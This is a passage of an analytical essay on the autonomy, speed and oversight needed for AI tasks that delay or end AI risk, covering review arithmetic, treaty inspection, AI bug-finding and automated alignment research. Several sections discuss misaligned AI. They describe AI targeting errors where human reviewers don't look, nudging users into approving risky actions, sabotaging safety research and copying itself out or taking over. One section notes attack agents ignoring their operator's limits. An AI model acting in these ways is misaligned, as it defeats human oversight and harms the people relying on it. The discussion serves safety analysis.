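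More generally, a job of *n* steps with reliability *r* per step and a review every *k* steps needs (*n*/*k*) / *r<sup>k</sup>* reviews on average. For the 100-step job, this gives:

| Steps between reviews | Average number of reviews | Average number of steps done and checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 165 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 273 |

Less frequent reviews interrupt the reviewer less, but after a mistake the system has to redo more work, and the reviewer has to find one bad step among a hundred.

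Review can therefore make up for a short time horizon. The model with the 40-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a 40-hour job alone, but by the same formula it succeeds at a four-hour task about 91 percent of the time. If people can divide the job into ten four-hour blocks and check each one, eleven reviews are again enough. But many long jobs don't divide so neatly. METR chooses tasks that can't be trivially split, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An error in one block of such a job may go unnoticed until three blocks later.

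A longer job needs proportionally more reviews. A 1,000-step job has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of coming out right without review. If someone reviews it every ten steps, it needs only about 111 reviews, which would take one person roughly nine hours at five minutes each.

A million copies of the 100-step job need about eleven million reviews. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 920,000 hours, a year's work for about 500 people. If all the jobs had to be done on the same day, reviewing them would take about 115,000 people.

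A single job a million times as long would need as many reviews as a million copies, because the number of reviews depends on the total number of steps. But many copies will usually overwhelm human reviewers sooner than one long job will. The blocks of a long job come one after another, so a single reviewer can keep up as long as checking a block takes less time than doing it (the waiting this causes is a matter of speed). Copies run at the same time, and an operator with enough chips can start a million as easily as one. Their tasks needn't be long either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

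Operators need fewer reviews if they check only a sample. If they check one block in a hundred, the million jobs need only about 100,000 reviews, but well over half of the jobs will still contain an error. That may be tolerable for product descriptions, but not if a single error could start a war. Operators can also make one decision cover many actions, as when an engineer approves a software update that then goes to a million computers. This works if the computers are alike, but if the engineer is wrong, the mistake goes to all of them.

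### When the reviewer can't recognise a failure

The sums above assume that errors occur at random, so that a second attempt at a failed block is as likely to succeed as the first. Real failures are more likely to recur. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the model always fails at a block, retrying it won't help and a person has to do it.

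The calculations also apply only if somebody can undo a failed block. Nobody can take back an accusation sent to a foreign government, so the review has to happen before anyone sends it.

Above all, they depend on the assumption that the reviewer can recognise a failure. If the reviewer notices only 80 percent of the bad blocks, the 100-step job comes out right about 81 percent of the time, and about 190,000 of the million jobs go out with an error. If the reviewer notices half of the bad blocks, a job comes out right 60 percent of the time. A reviewer who notices none of them approves all ten blocks, and the job has the same 37 percent chance of coming out right as it had with no reviewer.

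Reviewers miss things for several reasons. Some work is hard to judge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, for example, that people can compare an AI's summary of a document with a human's, but have much more trouble evaluating a long-term plan that trades off several values. Experts also miss plain mistakes. OpenAI had to withdraw three AI-written mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. Reviewers also get bored. Feng and colleagues worry that they will start approving actions without checking them, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions.

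That last possibility undermines the arithmetic, because a reviewer's 80 percent would come from a record of honest mistakes. A system that is trying to get its work past the reviewer, or that training has rewarded for doing so, will tend to fail where the reviewer doesn't look. The record is weak evidence of how many of those failures the reviewer would catch.

### A test for any task

Feng and colleagues propose measuring how much help an agent needs through what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. The agent's result is the least human involvement it needs to pass.

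How independently an agent can work on a task depends on how much help it needs to succeed and on which steps people may want to decide themselves, even when the agent would get them right. So anyone planning a strategic task should ask which steps need a human decision, how many there will be, and whether the people deciding can tell a good choice from a bad one.

A task needs human decisions mainly at steps that cannot be reversed or that commit someone to something. In an arms inspection, an agent can read meters on its own, but a person should decide whether to accuse a government of cheating. It is better for people to mark these steps in advance, because an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential.

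Counting the decisions a task requires shows whether there are enough people to make them. If a treaty covers 200 data centres and each gets a monthly report, five or six full-time inspectors could review all 2,400 reports a year, at half a day per report. If the treaty instead required a ruling on every program run in those buildings, and each building ran 10,000 a day, inspectors would have to make two million rulings a day, which no inspectorate could do by hand.

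People can judge an AI's decisions to the extent that they can check the evidence themselves. If the AI reports a hidden second building, an inspector can drive there and look, but the inspector has to trust the AI if its evidence is a faint pattern across thousands of electricity meters that no analyst can reproduce. Even one decision that people can't check makes human review insufficient, because the AI has to be trustworthy enough to make that decision alone.

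## How much speed a task needs

People may be able to judge every important decision in a task but still be too slow to make them in time. How much this matters depends on the task, because "speed" covers four different demands.

*Reaction time* is how soon a system responds to an event, and it matters most against a fast opponent. If an automated attack can copy a model out of a data centre in 40 seconds, a defence that takes a minute to respond is too slow to stop it, however sophisticated it is.

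*Thinking speed* is how fast a system gets through a single line of thought, in which each step depends on the one before. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that can do what a human mind does, only much faster, a *speed superintelligence*. His simplest example is a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It could order a replacement for a dropped teacup while the cup was still falling, but delivery would take as long as usual.

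*Output* is how much work a whole group of copies completes in a given time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, points out that adding copies helps only if the job divides into parts, that the copies lose time communicating, and that no single part gets done any sooner. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one.

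A task may also have a deadline. In the 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky estimated that, at best, there will be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have AGI. Somebody has to complete a pivotal act in that time, before too many others have systems that could destroy the world. The deadline covers everything the act involves, including work that no AI can speed up. If building a factory takes 80 of the 90 days available, an AI that designs it in an hour instead of a day saves less than a day.

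The speed a task needs affects how much time people have to approve an AI's actions. Nobody can approve an action that has to happen within half a second, but a three-month deadline may leave time for hundreds of approvals. An AI arms inspector that files one report a month could work at human speed and still be on time.

### Fast actions and slow decisions

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 showed what can happen when financial markets move faster than people can follow. A mutual-fund company's computer program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended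 up with only about 200 more than before. The price of the contracts fell by about 3 percent in four minutes, and the wider stock market fell too.

Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the pause gave buyers a chance to return and led to the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but US regulators also found that prices steadied when trading resumed. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their account of the event, which had lasted about 36 minutes.

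Somebody could have halted trading by hand within those four minutes, if anyone had understood what was going on. Many market events are too short even for that. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports frequent crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds in share prices from 2006 to 2011. Since nobody controls the market in real time, the study concludes that protection has to come from choosing the trading rules carefully beforehand. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr likewise write in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) that algorithmic trading makes it extremely difficult to step in and stabilise a market.

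The five-second pause was faster than any human response, but people had chosen the rule behind it in advance. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues more generally from this kind of case that speed is often critical in *tactical* tasks, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where anyone who keeps a person at the controls may lose to a rival who doesn't. In *strategic* decisions, the quality of the choice matters more, and there is usually time to think. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades, yet which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice.

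Ordinary organisations can also react quickly because they prepared in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop employee who sees someone stealing chewing gum. The employee can react at once because the company may have spent months or years working out its procedures and making sure that somebody would be there.

Drexler adds that an AI good enough to make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer excellent options and let a person choose. A leader in a hurry could pick one in moments. Drexler therefore sees little reason for leaders to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, because doing so would save very little time and carry a growing risk of choices the leaders did not want.

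An arms race is the hardest test of this argument because it can shorten the time for strategy as well as for tactics. Drexler expects that few events will require a large, unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that governments would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

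The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb test in 1945. If technology had moved ten times faster, the same advances in weapons would have taken about 28 months. AI could have helped the diplomats with drafting and analysis, but governments would still have needed time to trust one another, and parliaments would have needed time to ratify the treaty. A country that spent a week deliberating would have fallen as far behind as it did in ten weeks at the old pace.

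Nobody knows how far strategic time could shrink. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same series of guides, reconstructs Bostrom's argument that a human-level AI would take anywhere from minutes to years to become the main force behind its own improvement. The guide's author doubts that the argument holds. Leaders can follow Drexler's advice if this takes years, but if it takes minutes, only the decisions people made beforehand will count.

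Drexler says people can prepare for emergencies by approving a strategy in advance and building in a lot of flexibility. This allows a fast response, but the AI decides whatever the strategy leaves open. An order to stop a rival's project by whatever means the situation calls for would leave nearly everything to the AI's judgement, unlike the exchange's safeguard, which left nothing to a computer's. So when there is less time to act, either people have to foresee more or the system needs more autonomy. Having a leader choose from a list of options doesn't avoid this problem, because someone with thirty seconds to choose depends heavily on whatever wrote the list.

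The flash crash was also an unusually easy emergency, because the exchange could stop both buyers and sellers, and a five-second halt would do little harm. A defender can't pause an attacker in the same way. Planners should therefore look for a safe default, such as cutting a data centre's outside connections at the first sign of theft, before concluding that a task needs machine-speed judgement. A fixed rule can trigger this default in milliseconds, and people can then take an hour to decide what to do next.

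### What a slow step costs

People can stay involved in a task that requires fast thinking, high output or meeting a deadline, but they slow the work down. How much they slow it depends on how much of the job they do.

Suppose that people now do a whole job at human pace. An AI that works *s* times faster takes over everything except a fraction *h*. The job now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its original time, so

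overall speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. A faster AI shrinks only the (1 − *h*)/*s* part. Even if the AI took no time, the job would still take a fraction *h* of its original time, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/*h*.

| Share of work at human pace | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
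| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If people still do a tenth of the work, replacing an AI that is 100 times faster than they are with one that is 10,000 times faster barely speeds up the task. Cutting people's share to a hundredth speeds it up far more, so anyone in a hurry will be tempted to remove people from the process.

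An AI can produce a large gain in speed without thinking especially fast itself. In an example from Yudkowsky's page on pivotal acts on LessWrong, an AI uploads fifty researchers, who then run at 10,000 times normal speed. The AI only needs to be fast enough to finish the scanning device before the deadline.

Fifty researchers at that speed do as many hours of work per day as 500,000 researchers at normal speed. But the 500,000 would have only one day to learn from one another's results, while each of the fifty would experience about 27 years. Yudkowsky values the plan because it would allow decades or centuries of unhurried research in which each step can build on the last, though he notes that the researchers might still fail.

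Now suppose the copies must stop once per subjective day (a day as they experience it) and wait for someone outside to spend ten minutes approving their work. Their day lasts 8.64 seconds on an outside clock, or 608.64 seconds with the approval. The overall speedup is therefore 86,400 / 608.64, or about 142, and the copies spend almost 99 percent of the outside time waiting. The formula gives the same speedup, with *h* equal to ten minutes out of a day, or 0.69 percent.

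Less frequent approvals restore much of the speed:

| Ten-minute approval | Overall speedup | Time each researcher gets in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Once per subjective day | 142 | 35 years |
| Once per subjective week | 916 | 229 years |
| Once per subjective month | about 3,000 | about 750 years |
| Never | 10,000 | 2,500 years |

Daily approval removes more than 98 percent of the speed but still leaves 35 years of research in the shortest window that Yudkowsky allows. If 35 years is enough, the task can be done with daily approval, provided that approvers are available at every hour of the day. With a single approver working eight hours a day, the speedup falls to about 47 and the research to about 12 years.

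Whether a given speed is enough also depends on how fast everyone else is working. Yudkowsky contrasts his plan with an arms race in which the fifty uploaded researchers go no faster than the rest of the world. If a rival ran its own uploads at the same speed without approvals, it would get 70 times as much thinking done as the team that stopped every day for approval. Each side would then have a reason to drop its approvals, even if both preferred to keep them.

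The approver also needs enough time to judge the work. Ten minutes is very little for a day's work by fifty researchers, and with weekly approval the same ten minutes would have to cover nearly a researcher-year. The copies could keep working during the review, but they would do about ten weeks of work in those ten minutes and might have to discard it if the approver objected.

Steps that don't involve people can also be slow. If the researchers wanted to test an idea by training an AI model for a week on ordinary computers, they would wait about 190 years of their own time for the result. In the formula, *h* has to include every step that can't go faster, whether or not a person does it. Fast minds therefore help most with problems that can be solved by thought alone or with very quick experiments.

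### Human bottlenecks in software

Software development is a good place to look for these limits because AI speeds up writing code far more than the rest of the job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

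Developers who used autocomplete tools, interactive agents and agents that work unattended made 180 percent more commits (small recorded changes to a program), but they worked on 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't increase. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

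Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with fresh effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between that output and human effort. At zero, extra code would be worthless without matching human work, and well above 1, code could largely replace that work. In their model, unlimited output from one stage multiplies the next stage's output by at most

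(1 − *θ*)<sup>*σ*/(*σ* − 1)</sup>

if human effort there stays fixed. Here *σ* is the elasticity, and *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. With *σ* at 0.25 and *θ* at one half, the limit is 1.26, so an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by just 26 percent. The limit is this low partly because the calculation doesn't let developers move the time they save on coding into review.

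Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of *h*, the share of work that remains at human pace. If releases come only 1.3 times as fast, *h* can be at most 1/1.3, or 77 percent. If the rest of the work sped up only as much as commits did, *h* would be about 64 percent. These figures are loose because a count of releases doesn't measure their size or quality, but they suggest that most of the work of releasing software still moved at human speed. The backlog of software flaws that AI has found but nobody has fixed also suggests this.

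*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how one company dealt with its bottleneck. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer took ten months to go from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. By the researchers' more cautious estimate, AI use multiplied output by about 1.46, and a company-wide trend accounts for the rest.

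The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company kept up mainly by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

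This doesn't seem to have done obvious damage. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The company could reverse a bad change, which made lighter review a reasonable risk. A government that sped up its treaty inspections in the same way might find its mistake only after it had accused another country of cheating.

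## What tasks that buy time demand

Forethought and Carlsmith each list many ways to use AI to reduce the dangers of AI. Four kinds of work appear on both lists: producing evidence that helps governments agree to slow down, verifying limits on AI training, finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them, and doing safety research. Safety research doesn't delay anyone by itself, but it is the main thing people hope to do with a delay.

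The table shows the minimum each task would need from an AI system if people did the parts they can reasonably do. Breadth is narrow if the task falls within one field, medium if it spans several, and wide if it spans most kinds of professional work. Autonomy follows Feng and colleagues' levels, which run from L1, where a person leads the work, to L5, where a person only watches. The entries are all rough judgements.

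| Task | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a slowdown | Wide | Experienced analyst | L2 | Weeks | A few copies |
| Verifying training limits | Medium | Expert inspector | L4 | Days, without a break | Hundreds of sites |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Narrow | Top security specialist | L5 for the search, L4 for the fix | Hours to days | Thousands of programs |
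| Safety research directed by humans | Medium | Leading researcher | L3 | Decades of work in a few years | Thousands of copies |

### Evidence that helps governments agree

Suppose two governments are considering a joint limit on AI training. Their officials want to know how soon each side could build dangerous AI, what a slowdown would cost, how a rival might cheat and what wording both parliaments would ratify. Answering these questions takes computer science, economics, military knowledge, law and at least two languages, so the task needs breadth. An AI system has to be about as good as an experienced analyst in each field, because the officials already have analysts and worse advice would add nothing.

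Forecasting may be the easiest part to improve. Carlsmith points out that it gives developers concrete, numerical feedback for training and judging a system. Forethought hopes that a forecaster with a strong record, trusted by both sides, could bring the two sides' expectations closer together. But a system with a strong record on elections and product launches could still be wrong about whether a future model could overpower humanity, since there are no past cases to test such forecasts against.

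Forethought suggests that AI could help with negotiation by exploring a large range of possible agreements and working out what different coalitions would think of them. A few copies, working alongside people (L2), could produce a short list for diplomats in a few weeks. A treaty with 20 clauses, each in three possible versions, has about 3.5 billion combinations, but the task doesn't need many copies because the searching happens inside a computer.

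More autonomy would not help the governments. A treaty binds a country because its government agreed to it, so a treaty that an AI signed on its own initiative would not bind it. The other tasks also depend on existing human institutions, which act on the advice, designs or findings that the AI produces. Governments decide what to do about a violation that an inspector reports, the *maintainers* of a program (the people who look after its code) decide which changes go into it, and a laboratory decides whether to adopt a new safety method. These institutions need more expert work in more fields than they have now, and a broad model can supply it.

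If safety comes from a very large number of separate improvements, as Carlsmith thinks it could, no single piece of advice has to be right. Officials can then discard any advice they doubt and lose little, which they couldn't do if the plan depended on one decisive action.

Human approval doesn't make advice harmless, though. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group gain power at everyone else's expense, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats. People might willingly approve every step of either, so requiring their approval gives some protection against an AI whose goals differ from theirs, but none when their own goals are harmful.

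### Verifying limits on training

Carlsmith suggests that AI could help develop monitoring mechanisms built into chips, and inspection methods that protect privacy and both sides can trust. People can do this engineering work with an AI assistant and test a prototype for months before anyone relies on it. Running the inspections is more demanding, because a violation can begin at any time.

How quickly inspectors must notice a violation depends on how quickly someone can commit one. Take a treaty that forbids any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and assume that each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second.

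| Chips in the run | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days |

With monthly reports, inspectors would detect the run on 10,000 chips well before it passed the limit, but they might not detect the run on 100,000 chips until afterwards. If governments then need two weeks to agree on a response, inspectors have about two weeks to detect the run on 100,000 chips, and they can't detect the run on a million chips early enough. For runs that fast, governments would have to agree beforehand on an automatic response, such as cutting power to the chips until inspectors arrive. Verification therefore has to be continuous, but for most violations a reaction within days is enough.

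Continuous monitoring requires far more decisions than people can make. In the earlier example, 200 data centres ran a total of two million programs a day. An AI could screen all of them and refer the 20 most suspicious to human inspectors. The inspectors would decide on every accusation, but the AI would clear the other 1,999,980 programs by itself. This human review would protect governments from false accusations, but it would not catch violations the AI missed, because the inspectors would never see those programs.

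Random checks would help, because a forbidden training run has to be large. If human inspectors pick 100 chips at random each day and check what each is computing, they have a 63 percent chance of hitting a run that uses 1 percent of the chips (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Within three days the chance is 95 percent. At an hour per chip, each day's checks would take about 13 people. The checks would catch an AI inspector that missed large runs, by mistake or deliberately, if people could recognise a forbidden run when they saw one. They wouldn't find an undeclared data centre.

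Secrecy makes recognition harder. Part of an AI inspector's appeal is that it needn't leak, because operators can erase its memory after it reports whether a site has complied, whereas a person who has read a company's training code can't forget it. But then nobody else can check the AI's reasons. A government accused of cheating could blame a malfunction, and its accuser would have no evidence to show. The treaty could let a few human inspectors whom both sides accept see the evidence behind every alert and behind a sample of the clean reports. This would give up some secrecy in return for human review. Otherwise both governments would have to trust the AI outright, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it.

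The breadth is medium because the AI needs to understand chips, electricity and contracts, while human inspectors can interview officials and visit sites. The AI needs expert skill because the people being inspected may try to fool it. Each site needs at least one copy, so the scale is in the hundreds. Autonomy is at L4 because the AI works alone until it finds something that needs a human decision. Forethought also raises the possibility that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions themselves. The AI would then act on violations instead of only reporting them, and if the enforcement were permanent, the task would no longer be one of buying time.

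### Finding and fixing software flaws

A treaty on training wouldn't stop someone from stealing a finished model. Whoever received the stolen copy would catch up with the leading developer without doing the research. Better security would make theft harder, and Carlsmith adds that it would also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself off its developer's computers or break into other people's.

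AI already does a lot of this work. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that finds flaws, confirms them and helps fix them, and OpenAI has offered it as Codex Security since March 2026. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google's CodeMender builds attacks and runs them in a closed test environment to see whether a flaw is exploitable. A working attack is good evidence for a human reviewer because it is much easier to check than an argument that an attack might be possible.

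Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives outside partners access to its Mythos model so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and reports what it finds to their maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
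| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received reports of | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Some of these stages overlap, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check.

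The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes, using the status of each entry in Anthropic's public ledger. It found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Cornelißen (2026, *Glasswing*) compared the two sets of figures and found that the 629 patches include the 217. He also notes that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft make in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Maintainers had fixed either 4 or 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, depending on which count is used.

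When AI searches for software flaws, the bottleneck is the people who check what it finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, while the company's own work remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings between September 8 and November 2, nearly twice as many as the outside firms had checked since the project began. By the speedup formula, finding flaws even faster would barely help.

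Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period, which VulnCheck treats as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. On that definition, the rise is evidence of how much sorting AI findings need, and it doesn't show that anyone else found the flaws first.

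Attackers don't wait for the sorting to finish. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack at the end of August in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents against a print-management program. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had been public for four days, and they broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The attacker also had trouble with misalignment, because the agents ignored a list of 28 countries they had been told to avoid.

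Defenders are much slower. Moody's found that they take a median of 87 days to patch flaws already known to be under attack, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready has also become less effective. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit before the patch was public, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about.

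In response, Anthropic is shortening the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The 90-day period was based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Anthropic thinks neither is still true. It still allows extra time for some flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

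This task is an exception to the idea that buying time mainly requires breadth. It requires great skill in a single field, applied to thousands of programs within days or hours. It is less clear that the work must be done without people. If checking a possible flaw takes half a day, about 86 specialists could check all 37,966 in a year, a small workforce for a government that considers the matter urgent. Approving patches takes only one decision per flaw, however many computers run the program.

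Repairs are harder to staff than checks because they require people who know the particular program. False reports take up time those people could spend on repairs. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. VulnCheck records that they rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

Letting AI write and install the patches unchecked would remove the queue, but the patches may be bad. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes or adding code that passed the tests but left the cause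 in place. Stronger models have come out since, and easier flaws would have given better results. But Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that benchmark scores often miss the difference between stopping a crash and fixing the bug, so a better score wouldn't show that the patches fix the bugs.

Checking more before reporting seems to work better. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's small scanning service checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80 percent are now fixed. He has an interest in promoting the service, and a small set of flaws may have been easier to fix, but the gap between 80 percent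 and 12 percent is large.

Owning the software also helps. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Those issues may be less serious than the open-source flaws, but Anthropic could also fix them without persuading anyone else. An AI company trying to protect its models from theft is in the same position with its own code, though not with the open-source programs it relies on.

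The search can run at L5, because a wrong finding wastes only the time it takes to reject it. The fix should stay at L4, with a person approving each patch, unless an attack is already under way and leaves no time for approval.

### Safety research directed by humans

Carlsmith thinks the most important of these uses is automated alignment research, in which AI researches how to make AI do what people intend. Richard Ngo has suggested it as a narrow pivotal act. AI systems already grade other models' outputs during training and check their written reasoning for signs of cheating. Carlsmith imagines later systems carrying out whole projects, from proposing and criticising an idea to running the experiment and interpreting the result.

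Safety research needs mathematics, programming, statistics and some philosophy, so its breadth is medium. It needs more skill than the other tasks because researchers have to find answers that nobody has yet. In late 2026, AI models still lacked part of that skill. Safety researchers often have to design new tests of AI systems, and models failed at that job for METR.

L3 is enough autonomy if people choose the questions and judge the answers while the AI plans and runs the experiments. People can judge some answers much better than others. They can test whether a new method finds a fault they have hidden in a model, but they have no similar test for an argument that the method will still work on a system cleverer than any that exists. Carlsmith worries about failures of evaluation like this, and also that power-seeking AI systems would sabotage safety work in particular while doing other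 work well. A good record in ordinary programming would then be poor evidence that their safety research was honest.

This research has to finish before the delay ends, but it doesn't require quick reactions. If human teams would need 20 years and the delay lasts three, the work has to go nearly seven times faster, so steps that depend on people or slow experiments can take up at most 15 percent of those 20 years. Reaching that speed probably requires running thousands of copies of the AI at once, on problems that can be divided among them.

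The work may also start late. Carlsmith fears that AI will become good at making AI more capable long before it becomes good at safety research. Forethought thinks that even a small effort could reverse the order in which these abilities arrive. It suggests collecting human researchers' working notes now as training data and building good measures of performance on the tasks that matter. Both steps would improve skill at a chosen task without making the system more autonomous.

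### Why a delay has to be renewed

When a two-year pause ends, the danger that led to it is still there, and somebody has to secure another two years. Those may be harder to secure than the first two, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computation.

Suppose the computation needed for dangerous AI halves every year, so the treaty has to cover data centres half as large each year, and each halving doubles the number of sites. The earlier example had 200 sites and half a day of human work on each monthly report.

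| Years since the treaty began | Sites to inspect | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | 3,200 | about 90 |
| 10 | about 205,000 | about 5,600 |

Large governments can afford even 5,600 inspectors. But there would be constant pressure to let the AI sign first the routine reports and then the doubtful ones, and the task would gradually move from L4 towards L5 without anyone deciding that it should.

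Delays also have to succeed repeatedly. If each year's renewal has a 90 percent chance of success, the delay has only about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, it needs about a 99 percent chance of renewal each year. Several efforts may have to succeed at once. If the treaty, its verification and the security of existing models each have a 95 percent chance of surviving a given year, the chance that all three survive five years is only 46 percent.

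These sums assume that every year is equally hard and that failures are independent. Carlsmith considers that the world may have a limited budget of restraint, which would make later years harder and would be a reason to save the budget for when AI can help most. He also sees how later years could be easier. Governments that have already slowed down once have practice, working inspectorates and allies, and may find the next agreement easier. Some work also lasts. A patched flaw stays patched, and if AI could prove mathematically that important programs are secure, defenders would only need to check new code each year.

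The AI doing the work may also have to improve, because defenders can't rely on an old model for long if their opponents get newer ones. But if it keeps improving, it eventually leaves Carlsmith's sweet spot. It could then take over, and people would depend on it choosing not to. A pause strict enough to prevent this would also hold back the AI used for safety research, leaving researchers with only the models they already had.

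A single model that did all four tasks would have to meet the highest demand in every column of the first table. It would need the breadth of a government's analysts, the skill of a leading researcher, and the ability to search software unsupervised, in thousands of copies, within hours. Such a model would be much more capable than most of the individual tasks require. A developer could still give each copy only the permissions its job requires, or use separate systems for some of the jobs.

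The renewals must continue until safety research succeeds or somebody makes the restriction permanent. With a 90 percent chance of renewal each year, research that takes seven years has slightly less than an even chance of finishing in time.

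## What tasks that end the risk demand

A task that ended the risk would make those renewals unnecessary. Yudkowsky's example is a swarm of microscopic machines that melts every GPU in the world. Other people hope for a permanent worldwide ban on dangerous AI, which governments would back with force if necessary. Others hope for a complete solution to alignment that everyone building powerful AI would adopt.

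The table rates these candidates on the same properties as the tasks that buy time. The ratings are again rough judgements of what an AI would have to supply if people did the parts they reasonably could.

| Task | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting all GPUs | Medium | Far beyond any human engineer | L5 | Days, before owners can react | Everywhere there is a GPU |
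| Permanent ban with enforcement | Medium | Expert inspector | L4 at most | Days, without a break | Every large data centre |
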